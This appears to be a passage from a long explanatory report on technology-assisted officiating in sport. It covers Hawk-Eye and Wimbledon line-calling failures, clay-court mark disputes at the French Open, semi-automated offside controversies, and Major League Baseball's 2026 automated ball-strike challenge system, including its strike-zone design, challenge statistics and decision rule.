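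One failure in 9,000 matches is an excellent record, but it makes the system look slightly better than it is because most matches have no close call on the goal line. Hawk-Eye didn't give the more useful figure, failures per close call. The system failed again in September 2022, when Huddersfield Town were denied a goal against Blackpool in England's second division, which had no VAR. The record also covers only one company's product. France's professional league dropped a rival system, GoalControl, in 2018 after a run of errors.

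A rare failure can still have serious consequences. Villa avoided relegation in 2020 by one point. If they had lost that match 1–0 and every other result had stayed the same, they would have been relegated and Bournemouth would have stayed up on goal difference.

### Tennis without line judges

Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025. According to the All England Club's *Operational updates for The Championships 2025* (2024), the system makes all the "out" and "fault" calls that line judges used to make. RNZ (2025) reported that it uses more than 450 cameras across 18 courts. Software combines their images to estimate where the ball landed, and a recorded voice makes a call only if it was out.

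Hawk-Eye long quoted an average error of 3.6 millimetres for its tennis system, but an average gives little information about the worst calls. If most errors are around 2 millimetres, a few can be 10 or more without moving the average much. Players used to be able to ask for an electronic check of a line judge's call, but a player who loses a point to one of these larger errors has no remedy, because there is no one to ask for a check of the machine.

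In 2026 Wimbledon added video review. According to SuperSport's *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026), players can use it to contest the chair umpire's rulings on matters such as whether a ball bounced twice or touched a player, but electronic line calls remain final. Players on the six courts that have video review can request it as many times as they like.

Some players would like to question the machine's calls. At Wimbledon in 2025, Emma Raducanu described some calls as "dodgy", and Belinda Bencic, who usually likes the technology, said it was "not correct" there, according to the BBC's *'Human error'*. Iga Swiatek also had doubts but said she had to trust the calls. Their comments show that players can still want to challenge a call after losing the right to do so. They don't show that the system was inaccurate, because a player judging a fast ball from the far end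 of the court can't reliably check the cameras, and nobody independent re-measured the disputed calls.

### Wimbledon's missing calls

The worst incident of that tournament involved a ball that was clearly out. In a fourth-round match on Centre Court, Russia's Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from taking a 5–4 lead in the first set when a backhand from Britain's Sonay Kartal landed long and the system made no call. Pavlyuchenkova stopped, and the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play and phoned to find out whether the system was working. He then announced that it had been unable to track the point and ordered the players to replay it. Kartal won the replayed point and the game. "They stole the game from me," Pavlyuchenkova told the umpire, though she went on to win the match.

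The club first described the failure as "operator error" on that one point. It later found that someone had switched off the tracking on part of one side of the court for a whole game, during which the system missed three calls. Helwerth, an experienced umpire, had called the other two himself without realising that the tracking was off.

Under the rule quoted by the BBC, the chair umpire makes the call if the system fails to, and the players replay the point only if the umpire can't tell whether the ball was in. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her after the match that he had seen the ball land out. If so, he should have given her the point and the game. Sally Bolton, the club's chief executive, assumed that he hadn't seen it properly, in which case a replay was correct. Fendrich (2025) reported Bolton's view in *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system*, along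 with Pavlyuchenkova's suspicion that the decision favoured a British player at Wimbledon.

So the dispute moved to the umpire, Helwerth, the one person on court who still had discretion. He was allowed to correct the machine, but he had to do it in front of a full Centre Court, against a home player, without knowing why the system had made no call. Pavlyuchenkova thought he was probably scared to take such a big decision. The former champion Pat Cash was baffled that he didn't call the ball out, since it had landed right in front of him. Neither of them can know what he saw. But an umpire who almost never has to call a line gets little practice at it, and ordering a replay will often feel safer than making a ruling.

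Bolton also blamed two other officials, one in charge of reviews and one working with Hawk-Eye, who should have told Helwerth that the system was down. The club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand. It said the error couldn't happen again, which is probably true of that particular error, but the change doesn't alert an umpire when the tracking has stopped for some other reason.

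Two days later, in a quarter-final between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov, the system made the opposite error. The recorded voice called "out" on a ball that was clearly in, and the umpire ordered another replay. The club said the system hadn't recognised the start of the point because Fritz had begun to serve while a ball boy or girl was still crossing the court. According to RNZ, Khachanov said that without line judges the court seemed too big and the players felt lonely.

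For 2026, the club responded to feedback by adding "out" and "fault" signs to its scoreboards (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Wimbledon introduces video review on six courts for this year's tournament*, 2026). The signs should help when a crowd drowns out the voice or the loudspeakers fail. They wouldn't have helped Pavlyuchenkova, because the absence of a sign, like silence, means the ball was in.

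The failure at that year's qualifying tournament was much easier to notice. On 24 June 2026, one of the hottest days of the summer, part of the venue at Roehampton lost power and the line calling stopped everywhere. Umpires suspended sixteen matches, according to Bluewin's *Les matches des qualifs interrompus par une panne insolite*, and the players waited a little over an hour. Sport1's *Wimbledon* (2026) reported that the club had no line judges to take over. Britain's Dan Evans, who had just lost a close first set, took an ice bath during the break and lost the second 6–0. The audio had also failed two days earlier and affected play, according to CNA's *Line calling system glitch halts play at baking hot Wimbledon qualifying*.

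Evans had some reason to be annoyed, but nobody lost a point to a wrong call because of the power cut, since everyone knew the system was down and stopped playing. The Centre Court failure lasted only one game but caused a far bigger argument. An organiser choosing between a system that halts play whenever its calls may be unreliable and one that continues without warning should usually prefer the first, at least if the halts are rare.

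### Ball marks on clay

Players who doubt the machine on hard courts or grass have only their eyesight to go on, but on clay the ball leaves a mark that anyone nearby can judge. The French Open still relies on these marks. Line judges make the calls, and the chair umpire can inspect the mark.

In the fourth round of the 2026 tournament, Casper Ruud led João Fonseca 8–7 in the second-set tie-break, one point from winning the set. Fonseca hit a forehand close to the line, a spectator shouted, and play stopped. The umpire examined the mark and said "I don't see a space", meaning the ball had touched the line and was in. Television viewers then saw a ball-tracking image showing the ball out. Fonseca won the tie-break 10–8 and the match in four sets.

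Amélie Mauresmo, the tournament's director, defended keeping human officials by saying that electronic line calling had not been completely reliable at the clay tournaments leading up to Paris, according to NBC Sports' *French Open chief Amelie Mauresmo backs human judgment after Ruud line-call controversy* (2026). That is a weak argument by itself, since line judges aren't completely reliable either, and Mauresmo offered no figures to show which makes fewer mistakes on clay. Gilles Moretton, president of the French federation, has claimed that the machines have an error rate of up to 10%, according to EssentiallySports' *Casper Ruud Suffers Costly Blow After Disputed Call at French Open* (2026). We can't do much with that number without knowing how anyone measured it, or whether he meant all balls or only very close ones. If the machines got one ball in ten wrong, players at other clay events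 would surely be protesting.

Paul Hawkins, who invented Hawk-Eye, blames the marks instead. He told BBC Sport that a mark can look out when the ball clipped the line, according to EssentiallySports' *Ex-Pro Calls Out French Open Over Line Calling* (2026). He has a commercial interest, but the explanation is plausible, because a mark shows where the ball disturbed loose clay, which is not always where it first touched the court. It doesn't explain Ruud's case, though, where the mark looked in and the tracking showed the ball out. The umpire may have misread the mark, the mark may not have shown where the ball landed, or the cameras may have been wrong. The tournament has no third, more reliable measurement to settle the question.

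Hawkins also conceded that judging by marks is fair if the players accept it. Both players face the same umpire and the same clay, so an inaccurate method needn't favour either of them. But players will find it hard to accept the marks when television shows a different result a few minutes later. The former player Lucas Pouille argued that the French Open should either drop the line judges or stop showing the images, according to Tennis365's *What Casper Ruud had to say after disputed call*. Fabrice Santoro, another former player, likes the human officials but objects to having two refereeing systems in one sport, since Ruud would have been level at one set all at the US Open.

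Ruud himself took it calmly, saying that the ball was marginal and that it was a pity for him. Mauresmo said that players had given no real feedback in favour of the machines and that the tournament would review the matter for 2027.

| Grand Slam in 2026 | Who calls the lines | How a player can contest a line call | Video review of the umpire's other rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Open | Machine | No way to contest it | Yes |
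| French Open | Line judges and chair umpire | Ask the umpire to inspect the mark | No |
| Wimbledon | Machine | No way to contest it | Yes, on six courts |
| US Open | Machine | No way to contest it | Yes |

The men's and women's tours have introduced electronic calling at their own red-clay events, with mixed results. In Rome in 2026, smoke from celebrations at a nearby football match blocked the cameras' view and forced the umpire to stop play, according to EssentiallySports' *Roland Garros Lauded for Making 'Great Decision'* (2026). In Madrid, Elena Rybakina complained to the umpire about a call in her match with Zheng Qinwen. Clay seems to cause arguments under either system, because the television picture contradicts the umpire when line judges make the calls, and the mark may contradict the picture when machines do.

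### How semi-automated offside works

To make an offside decision, someone has to establish when a team-mate played the ball, where the attacker and the second-last defender were at that moment, and whether an attacker in an offside position became involved in play, as well as the position of the ball.

At the 2022 World Cup, FIFA's system used cameras around the stadium to track up to 29 points on each player's body 50 times a second, and a sensor in the ball sent data 500 times a second. The software models the players at the moment of the kick, compares the positions of the body parts that can legally score, and proposes an offside decision. The VAR then confirms the moment of the kick and the players involved before telling the referee.

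A sprinter can cover 20 centimetres between frames from a camera recording 50 frames per second, but only 2 centimetres between readings from the ball sensor. Even with perfect timing, somebody had to decide which moment of the kick counts, because the foot stays in contact with the ball for roughly a hundredth of a second, in which the same sprinter covers about 10 centimetres. The Laws use the first point of contact. A different rule would produce different offside decisions from the same data.

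Leagues also choose how much doubt to allow. When the Premier League introduced the technology in April 2025, it kept a tolerance of 5 centimetres in the attacker's favour. Zglinski proposed a thicker line of this kind, but two or three times as wide. At the 2026 World Cup, the system automatically alerted the assistant referees only if a player was more than 10 centimetres offside, according to Sports Illustrated's *FIFA Facing Further Scrutiny After Familiar Controversy*. The VAR had to check anything closer manually. FIFA's system dealt quickly with offsides that a good assistant might have spotted and left people to confirm the ones that nobody can judge by eye.

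### Qatar v Switzerland

One of those close calls came on the third day of the tournament. In the 14th minute of Switzerland's match against Qatar, the Qatari goalkeeper brought down Remo Freuler and the referee gave a penalty. Replays appeared to show that Freuler had been offside shortly before. The VAR checked and let the penalty stand, and Breel Embolo scored. Qatar equalised late and the match finished 1–1.

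Viewers were used to seeing a 3D animation after each offside check, but this time none appeared. FIFA explained hours after the match that "a brief technical outage" had prevented the system from generating the graphic. It said the outage hadn't affected the VAR, whose lines showed no attacker offside in either of the two situations just before the penalty. It also published still images, but Sports Illustrated observed that Freuler continued to look offside in them even with the lines drawn on.

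Gary Neville, the former England defender, complained on ITV that it was "like a dictatorship" to keep such evidence from the fans. Mint's *The World Cup's controversial tech-assisted referee decisions presage a rise in techno-cynicism* said the images appeared four hours later with lines drawn manually "to justify the decision".

A call this close was supposed to get a manual check, so the manual lines aren't suspicious in themselves, and FIFA's account may well be entirely true. But because the lines appeared four hours later, people could question whether the VAR had used them at all. Had they appeared within a minute, people could have argued only about whether they were in the right place. Viewers can try to judge the lines from a single still, although the camera angle makes this harder than it looks. To check that the still shows the moment of the kick, they would need the frames on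 either side or the data from the ball.

This outage was almost the reverse of the one at Wimbledon, where the measurement stopped and the umpire had to manage without it. According to FIFA, the measurement was fine this time and only the animation was missing, but that was enough to start the argument. It seems that the animation had helped a lot to persuade people, and that FIFA had no quick substitute for it.

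### The Manchester derby

On 13 September 2026, Manchester City won 1–0 at Manchester United with a goal that the officials misjudged but the measuring equipment got right. In the 60th minute, Joško Gvardiol crossed from the left, the ball flicked off United's Patrick Dorgu, and Erling Haaland scored at the far post. The assistant referee flagged Haaland offside, and he looked offside to most people watching.

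The check took almost three minutes. The league later released the audio, which Tribal Football's *VAR audio from Haaland's derby winner released* (2026) transcribed. The VAR asked for the semi-automated system, and the officials discussed the moment of the kick. The system's recommendation was onside because Dorgu's foot was slightly nearer the goal line than Haaland. There is no sign that this measurement was wrong, although United's manager, Michael Carrick, questioned where the officials had drawn the line from.

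But City's Enzo Fernández had also been in an offside position, near the middle of the six-yard box, where he dived to head the cross and missed. Under the Laws, a player in an offside position commits an offence if he clearly tries to play a ball close to him and this affects an opponent. United's defender Lisandro Martínez suggested afterwards that he had to deal with Fernández when he could have been defending against Haaland. The VAR should have considered that and sent the referee, again Michael Oliver, to the monitor. In the audio, the VAR repeatedly asks whether Fernández touched the ball, looks for another angle, sees a clear gap, and tells Oliver to award the goal.

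The VAR had replaced a judgement call with an easier question of physical fact, whether there had been a touch. Howard Webb, who runs the referees' organisation, Pro Ref, blamed "tunnel vision". That seems fair, and the technology may have contributed. The officials had spent most of three minutes on whether one player was a toe's length offside, and they approached the next question in the same way. One case can't establish that measuring makes officials worse at judging, but anyone who designs such a procedure should worry about this possibility.

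Pro Ref contacted United that evening to admit an error of judgement. According to the statement in iDNES.cz's *Haalandův gól neměl platit. Organizace anglických sudích uznala chybu v derby* (2026), the VAR had failed to recognise the likely effect of Fernández's position and should have recommended a review at the monitor. The statement leaves open what Oliver would have decided after a review, though most reports took it to mean that the goal should not have counted. *Premier League Manchester Derby Offside Error* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the league's Key Match Incidents Panel later ruled the VAR's intervention incorrect. According to LAOLA1's *Fehlentscheidung im Manchester Derby* (2026), the two video officials would apparently face consequences.

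The assistant had wrongly flagged Haaland offside, but the flag had probably led to the right result. Once the system showed that Haaland was onside, the VAR had to correct the reason for the decision. Enikos.gr's *Ένα γκολ, ένα λάθος, μια συγγνώμη και στη... μέση το VAR* (2026) pointed out that the proper procedure would have looked odd, because the referee would have gone to a monitor to review a goal he had already disallowed and then perhaps disallowed it again for a different reason.

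The league's attempt at openness made matters worse. During the match, its official account explained that Haaland was onside and that Fernández hadn't played the ball. Both statements were true, but within hours Pro Ref had said that the second was irrelevant. Centrum.cz's *Manchester City vyhrál derby neplatným gólem. VAR přiznal chybu, Carrick zuří* (2026) noted that the league had promised more transparency about VAR that season than ever before. A quick explanation can't make up for faulty reasoning, but this one made the mistake easy to find because it showed that the VAR had applied the wrong test.

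### What people still argue about

Nobody seems to have published a count of arguments or complaints before and after a sport automated its measured calls. Infobae's *Roland Garros y la última resistencia del tenis* (2026) lists fewer arguments among the obvious advantages of electronic line calling but gives no figures. The number of formal challenges can't be used for the comparison, because tournaments abolished challenges to line calls when they removed the line judges. Players very likely argue less about ordinary line calls than they did when there were line judges and no replays, but that is an impression.

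Researchers could test this fairly easily in tennis. Every spring, many of the same players move from clay tournaments with electronic line calling to the French Open, which doesn't use it. Researchers could watch a sample of matches from each and record how often, and for how long, players stop to dispute line calls. Because the French Open has longer men's matches and higher stakes, they would have to count disputes per close ball. The comparison would still be imperfect, but it would be better than relying on the incidents that make the news.

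Those incidents suggest that some arguments survive because they are about the rule itself. No camera could have shown the VAR in Manchester whether Fernández had affected Martínez. Tennis has similar rules, such as hindrance, which lets an umpire award a point to a player whose opponent distracted him. At Indian Wells in 2026, Jack Draper raised his hands in mid-rally because he thought a ball was out. Daniil Medvedev played on, lost the rally, asked for a review and was awarded the point. The Indian Express' *Wimbledon joins US Open, Australian Open in introducing VAR-like technology* (2026) objected that Medvedev wouldn't have complained had he won the rally.

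People can also dispute the tolerance, since a league could choose 5 centimetres or 10. This kind of argument is healthier than most, because the league can have it before the season starts, when nobody knows which club will benefit.

Arguments about proof are harder to avoid. Neville wanted FIFA to show its evidence immediately, while Pouille wanted the French Open to stop showing its tracking images. Both are right. FIFA's lines were the basis of the decision, so hiding them left people to guess how the VAR had reached it. In Paris, the umpire was not allowed to use the image of Fonseca's forehand, so showing it could only undermine her. A competition should publish the measurement that decided the call, and should either adopt a rival measurement or keep it off the screen. Keeping it off the screen is awkward, because broadcasters would have to withhold what may be the more accurate answer.

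System failures are rare but do the most damage because people have stopped preparing for them. Better cameras will make them rarer, but a cheaper improvement would be a third signal showing that the system has no measurement. Goal-line technology could alert the referee when its cameras lose the ball, and a line-calling system could show the umpire a light that goes out when tracking stops. With either signal, officials would have known in time that the decision was theirs.

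## What happens when the players decide when the machine steps in?

Tennis players lost the right to question a line call when tournaments gave every call to a machine. In 2026, Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional league in North America, kept umpires calling every pitch but began letting players ask a camera system to check calls they think are wrong. The system's decision is final. After two failed challenges, a team has to accept the umpire's calls.

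### How a challenge works

A pitcher throws the ball towards a catcher, and a batter standing beside home plate tries to hit it. If the batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind the catcher decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible area above the plate. The umpire calls a strike if it did and a ball if it didn't. A batter is out after three strikes and walks to first base after four balls.

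Under the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) challenge system, the batter, pitcher or catcher can contest a call by immediately tapping his cap or helmet. Managers, coaches and the other players may not take part, according to the *ABS Dashboard* on Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site. A roughly 10-second animation in the stadium then shows the path of the pitch and the edge of the zone. A team loses a challenge only if it fails. A team with none left gets one for each extra inning.

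Teams keep their successful challenges, so they can correct more calls when an umpire makes more mistakes. In one playoff game in October 2026, players challenged Lance Barrett's calls 12 times and won 10, according to the Associated Press's *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason*. If each team had been limited to two challenges, win or lose, the two teams could have corrected at most four calls.

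### Rewriting the strike zone

It took the league seven years of trials to decide which strike zone to use for automated calls, and the one it chose differs from the zone in its own rulebook. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) traces those trials through documents, visits to games, and interviews with seven league officials and eleven fans.

| | Rulebook zone | ABS zone |
|---|---|---|
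| Top | Midway between the batter's shoulders and the top of his trousers, in his batting stance | 53.5% of his standing height |
| Bottom | Just below his kneecap, in his batting stance | 27% of his standing height |
| Shape | A solid box above the whole plate | A flat rectangle above the middle of the plate |

The league measures height because the cameras couldn't measure a stance reliably enough. It tried a stance-based zone in 2023, but the tracking system had no measurement point between the hip and the shoulder, where the top of the zone lies.

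The league replaced the box-shaped strike zone with a flat rectangle to better match the calls players were used to. A curveball can drop so steeply that it clips the front of the box and still reaches the catcher very low. That pitch is a strike under the rulebook, but umpires usually call it a ball, and players complained when the machine called it a strike. Umpires warned the league that such calls would infuriate the teams and make people stop trusting the system. The league first put the rectangle at the front of the plate and later moved it to the middle.

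The league chose the two percentages partly for commercial reasons. It wanted batters to hit the ball more often because fans like action, and it tried setting the top of the strike zone between 51% and 56% of the batter's height. A smaller zone led to fewer strikeouts but more walks, so the league settled on one slightly smaller than the zone umpires had been calling. According to Fox News' *MLB's new automated strike zone has created a massive unintended consequence* (2026), 9.6% of batters walked in the first month of the 2026 season, up from 8.4% in 2025, though umpires were also calling fewer strikes.

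Wang and colleagues conclude that a technology used to enforce a rule effectively becomes the rule. That is true of the pitches that players challenge, but they challenge only about 3% of calls. For the rest, the rule is still whatever the umpire calls. The study is more convincing on what "accurate" means. Fans told the researchers that ABS was "99% accurate". It may well measure the ball that precisely, but the league adjusted the zone it measures against until players, umpires and fans would accept it.

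### Why the league kept its umpires

The league began its trials in 2019 with full automation, in which the machine called every pitch and the umpire heard the result through an earpiece. It began testing challenges too in 2022, and by 2024 it was testing only challenges. In a league survey that year, 47% of fans preferred challenges, 30% umpires alone and 23% full automation. Among players and coaches, the figures were 54%, 38% and 8%.

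In the league's own survey, 70% of fans wanted the machine to have some role, but 77% wanted umpires to keep making the first call. Only the challenge system met both preferences. Most of the fans who answered had never watched a major-league season under any of the automated options, so the survey measures their expectations more than their experience.

Wang and colleagues found that players and fans also wanted to protect "framing", a catcher's skill of catching a ball just outside the strike zone so smoothly that it looks like a strike. Baseball people admire framing, though an outsider might call it tricking the umpire, and some catchers owe their careers to it. Full automation would make it worthless, but it still works under the challenge system, where a skilful catcher may even fool the batter into not challenging. Deciding when to challenge has also become a skill.

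Umpires' preferences are less clear. League officials told the researchers that some umpires would prefer full automation, because then nobody could show their mistakes to a stadium crowd.

South Korea's top league has fully automated ball and strike calls since 2024, so baseball can be played that way. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, asked 32 people who watch a fully automated league what challenges would add. They named pitch framing and the pleasure of watching players decide whether to challenge, the same two things that mattered in America. But the researchers recruited these viewers from their own acquaintances, so the answers are only suggestive.

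### The first season

By mid-June, players had made 4,452 challenges and won 53.3% of them, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*. Over the regular season they made 10,557 challenges, or 4.35 a game, and won 5,686, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*.

| Who challenged | Challenges, full season | Success rate by mid-June | Success rate, full season |
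|---|---|---|---|
| Catchers | 5,610 | 59.4% | 59% |
| Batters | 4,765 | 47.4% | 49% |
| Pitchers | 182 | 34.8% | 40% |
| All | 10,557 | 53.3% | 54% |

*Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) lists 5,792 challenges by catchers, but that number must include the pitchers' 182, because otherwise the total would be too high.

Catchers do best at challenging calls because they crouch behind the plate and see the pitch coming straight at them. Batters see it from the side, and pitchers are more than 50 feet away and still moving. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* observed in April that batters also sometimes challenge out of frustration.

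In the first two rounds of the playoffs, players won 71 of 121 challenges, or 59%. Batters' success rate rose from 49% to 57%, but they made only 51 challenges, so four fewer wins would have left their rate at 49%.

### The wrong calls that nobody challenged

The cameras track nearly every pitch, even when no one challenges the call, so we can estimate how many mistakes stood. Verducci reports in *Eight Early Effects of ABS On MLB* that in the first weeks of the season, umpires called 861 strikes on pitches outside the zone, and batters got 167 of them (19%) overturned. Batters won roughly 2,300 challenges over the full season. If that was also 19% of the wrong strikes, umpires called about 12,000 wrong strikes and nearly 10,000 stood.

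Baseball Savant's figure for catchers is the best guide to how many pitches wrongly called balls went uncorrected. The average catcher captured 40% of the value available to him from challenges. Catchers and pitchers won about 3,400 challenges. If they also caught 40% of the pitches wrongly called balls, umpires made about 8,500 such calls, and about 5,000 stood.

That makes around 15,000 uncorrected calls, or six a game, compared with the 2.3 a game that players corrected. The estimate could easily be wrong by several thousand. Batters' early record may not represent the season, and catchers probably challenge costly mistakes more readily than trivial ones, so 40% of the value may be less than 40% of the calls. But the total of about eight and a half errors a game is plausible. Wang and colleagues cite ratings in which individual umpires got 91% to 96% of calls right in 2025, which means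 six to 13 errors in a game with about 146 called pitches.

Many of these errors were tiny, but players also left large ones unchallenged. Lee and colleagues looked at calls that were wrong by one to three inches when the team still had a challenge left. Depending on the distance, batters contested between 19% and 30% of these calls, and the fielding side contested between 31% and 65%.

In the accuracy test, *s* is about 28%, which is poor, but *f* is almost zero because a correct call stands when a player challenges it. Players can therefore be wrong in nearly half their challenges and still make the umpiring more accurate.

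### When is a challenge worth making?

A player who challenges is betting his team's chance to correct a later call. Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass*, worked out when the bet is a good one. Let *q* be the probability that the machine will overturn the call, *G* the runs the team can expect to gain if it does, and *L* the runs it can expect to lose later from having one challenge fewer. A player should challenge if:

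*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*

which is the same as:

*q* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals had to decide whether to challenge a call in the first inning of a game against the Los Angeles Dodgers. There were two outs, runners on first and second, and a full count, so the next ball or strike would end his turn. The umpire called strike three, which ended the inning. A successful challenge would have given Marte a walk and loaded the bases, which was worth 0.782 runs. A failed one would have used up one of the team's two challenges, a loss of 0.090 runs. So he needed only a 0.090/(0.782 + 0.090) = 10.3% chance of being right to justify a challenge.

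Marte didn't challenge the called strike, although tracking data showed the pitch was 2.43 inches outside the zone. He couldn't know that, and the researchers estimate that batters' impressions are typically off by about 2.9 inches. Because of this error, and because most called strikes are correct, the chance of an overturn was only 39% even if the pitch had looked exactly 2.43 inches outside to him. That was still nearly four times the chance he needed to make a challenge worthwhile. On average, challenging would have gained 0.39 × 0.782 = 0.31 runs from overturned calls and lost 0.61 × 0.090 = 0.05 runs from failed challenges.

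Nathaniel Lowe of the Cincinnati Reds successfully challenged a first-pitch strike with two outs and nobody on base, but the challenge was probably a bad bet. Turning the strike into a ball was worth just 0.032 runs, and a failed challenge would have lost 0.085. He needed to be 73% sure to justify challenging, and the model suggests that a batter would almost never be that sure about this pitch.

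How sure a player should be before challenging also depends on how many challenges the team has left and how much of the game remains. To challenge for a gain of 0.10 runs in the first inning, a home batter needs to be about 47% sure if his team has two challenges and 61% sure if it has one. Late in the game there is little reason to save a challenge, so it makes sense to try one that will probably fail. Players seem to understand this. They won 61% of their challenges in the first three innings but only 40% in the ninth, when they challenged most often, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trọng tài robot” đảo ngược 54% quyết định bị khiếu nại*. Atlanta's manager, Walt Weiss, gave his players much the same rule, telling them to be more certain when a moment matters less.

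Pipping-Gamón and colleagues tested their rule on 983 games from the second half of the season. It would have made 6.14 challenges a game and won 43.8% of them, while the players made 4.59 and won 54.7%. Yet the rule would have recovered 0.536 runs a game, 18.5% more than the players' 0.452. A team that judged its players by their overturn rate would have preferred the strategy that recovered fewer runs.

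The gain is an estimate because the researchers assumed that the rest of each game would have gone the same way after a different call. They also measured the gain in runs, and a run matters much more in a tied game than in a rout.

### Fewer ejections and more challenges

Baseball's rules forbid arguing about balls and strikes, and umpires eject players and managers who persist. Umpires ejected 173 people in 2025 and 121 in 2026, according to Grab Some Pine's *Ejections fell in baseball's first challenge season, except in the Giants dugout* (2026). Ejections by plate umpires, who call balls and strikes, fell from 139 to 60, while ejections by base umpires rose from 34 to 61.

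Those figures show who ejected people but not why. Worbowski's *90 Percent Fewer Ejections* repeats league data, first published by The Athletic, that sorts ejections by reason. Ejections over balls and strikes fell by 90%, while those over check swings rose by 65% and those over replay decisions by 89%. The account is second-hand, and it gives no counts, so the two increases may involve few people. But the 30% overall fall it reports matches the box scores.

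Ejections over ball and strike calls, which players can now challenge, fell 90% while other ejections rose. That is hard to explain without ABS, though a single before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Formal disputes rose from zero to more than four a game, but only because players previously had no way to appeal a ball or strike.

A check swing is a swing the batter tries to stop. The umpire decides whether he stopped in time, and the rulebook doesn't define exactly what counts as a swing. San Francisco's manager, Tony Vitello, got his seventh ejection of the season for arguing about a check swing. Game 2 of the World Series ended on another, when the first-base umpire ruled that Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz had swung.

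The league has been testing challenges to checked-swing calls in the minor leagues, using a limit of 45 degrees for the bat angle. Batters benefited in the tests, according to The Canadian Press' *Could checked-swing reviews curb strikeouts* (2026). If the major leagues adopt the rule, they will turn a judgement call into a measured one by choosing a number, as they did with the strike zone.

### Tennis, cricket and football

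Professional tennis introduced challenges in 2006. Line judges made the calls, and a player could ask for an electronic check, whose result was final. For most of the years that followed, players could make three failed challenges per set, plus one more in a tie-break. Lee and colleagues cite a 2012 study by the economist Ran Abramitzky and others, which found that players used their challenges almost as well as possible. Most big tournaments have since automated every line call. This was easier than it would be in American baseball, because the lines are painted on the court and fooling a line judge was not an admired skill.

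Cricket also lets teams challenge decisions, but the umpire's decision sometimes stands even after the system has tracked the ball. A batter can be out "leg before wicket" if his leg stops a ball that would have hit the stumps, the three posts behind him. The tracking system has to predict where the ball would have gone. If it would have missed the stumps, the batter is not out. If at least half the ball would have hit them, he is out, provided the rule's other conditions are met. If less than half would have hit, the result is "umpire's call", which means the original decision stands and the team that challenged does not lose its review.

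This acknowledges that the prediction is uncertain, but two identical deliveries can then produce opposite results, as identical tackles can under VAR. Baseball has no such margin, so a pitch that barely misses the zone is a ball. League officials have put the system's median error at 0.17 inches and said they were 99% confident that the error would be within 0.48 inches, according to a newspaper report that Wang and colleagues cite. The league could let the umpire's call stand whenever the pitch was within half an inch of the edge of the zone.

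It would be a bad trade, however, because umpires are far less precise than the cameras. Lee and colleagues' results imply that an umpire's chance of calling a strike rises from 27% to 73% as a pitch moves about 1.7 inches across the edge of the zone. Cricket has a better reason to defer to the umpire, since its cameras have to predict where the ball would have gone, while baseball's only record where it went.

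Football Video Support is football's version of the challenge for competitions that can't afford VAR. Each coach can request two reviews a match and keeps a request if the referee changes the decision. There is no video assistant, so the referee watches the replay alone and makes the final decision. This removes the argument about whether a VAR should have stepped in, because a coach who wanted a review could have asked for one. It doesn't help with fouls on which experienced referees disagree, since the decision is still one referee's opinion.

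In baseball's older video review, which covers plays such as whether a runner reached a base in time, people also make the final decision. In one earlier season, teams challenged 1,261 calls and got 633 overturned, according to Associated Press' *Half of MLB video review challenges led to overturned calls*. Officials confirmed 240 and let the other 388 stand because the replays were inconclusive. Nearly a third of the challenges ended without a clear answer, whereas ABS always gives one.

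### Should a league leave known errors standing?

The obvious objection to limiting challenges is that the league has already measured the pitch. Television viewers can often see within seconds that a call was wrong, yet it stands because the batter's team has run out of challenges or because he wasn't sure. Correction also depends on players' skill at challenging, which has little to do with whether the umpire was right. Over the season, Cincinnati gained a net 16.8 runs from challenges and Cleveland lost 13.4.

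Giving teams more challenges would help less than one might expect. Even the rule in *Challenge or Pass*, which uses two challenges about as well as anyone could, would have recovered only 40% of the runs lost to wrong calls, leaving about 0.81 runs a game. Early in a game, a second challenge is worth about 0.09 runs to a team, and a third should be worth less because the team would need it less often. Giving both teams a third would therefore recover less than a quarter of what remains. The main difficulty is that players can't see well enough which calls are wrong. Unlimited challenges would let them contest every close call that went against them, but the game would keep stopping for checks that full automation does without stopping play.

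For the same reason, limiting interruptions is a good argument for a cap on challenges only if a league has already decided to use them. The animations now take about 45 seconds of a game, which is very little, but calls relayed through an earpiece would take none.

The better defence of challenges is that they give the affected player a say, and that players and fans prefer them. But team-mates share a limited number of challenges, so the decision to use one isn't entirely the player's own. The Dodgers' Andy Pages lost 14 of his 25 challenges during the regular season, and after he lost another in the playoffs his manager forbade him to make any more. If an umpire wrongly calls Pages out, he now has to accept it so that a team-mate can challenge later.

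Even so, the league's choice seems reasonable for a game. Challenges correct more than two umpiring errors per game, introduce almost none, and have nearly ended one of baseball's oldest arguments. They still leave about six errors per game that full automation could have prevented. Those errors affect the players, but when players and coaches were asked, only 8% wanted the machine to make every call.

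## How do officials change their calls when a machine can overrule them?

Officials who know that a machine may publicly reverse their calls might call differently. They might take more care, take less care because the machine will catch their mistakes, or avoid the calls that would be most awkward to have reversed. Estimates of how many errors a challenge system corrects usually assume that officials would make the same initial calls without it. The best evidence on how officials respond comes from professional tennis, where players began challenging line calls in 2006.

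### Tennis before and after challenges

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compared 109 men's singles tennis matches from before players could challenge calls with 589 from afterwards. Hawk-Eye's cameras recorded where the ball landed in both periods, so the researchers could check every close call against the same standard, including those that nobody challenged.

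The camera records don't include the officials' calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. If a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, the officials must have treated it as in. If a first serve landed in and the server then hit a second serve, the officials must have called the first one out. The researchers used a separate record of challenges to recover the calls that Hawk-Eye had reversed. They checked 144 challenges against video and found that their method had assigned about 5% to the wrong point.

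After challenges began, officials called the closest balls in more often. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line (less than a third of a ball's width), the share wrongly called in rose 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the share wrongly called out fell 4.1 points.

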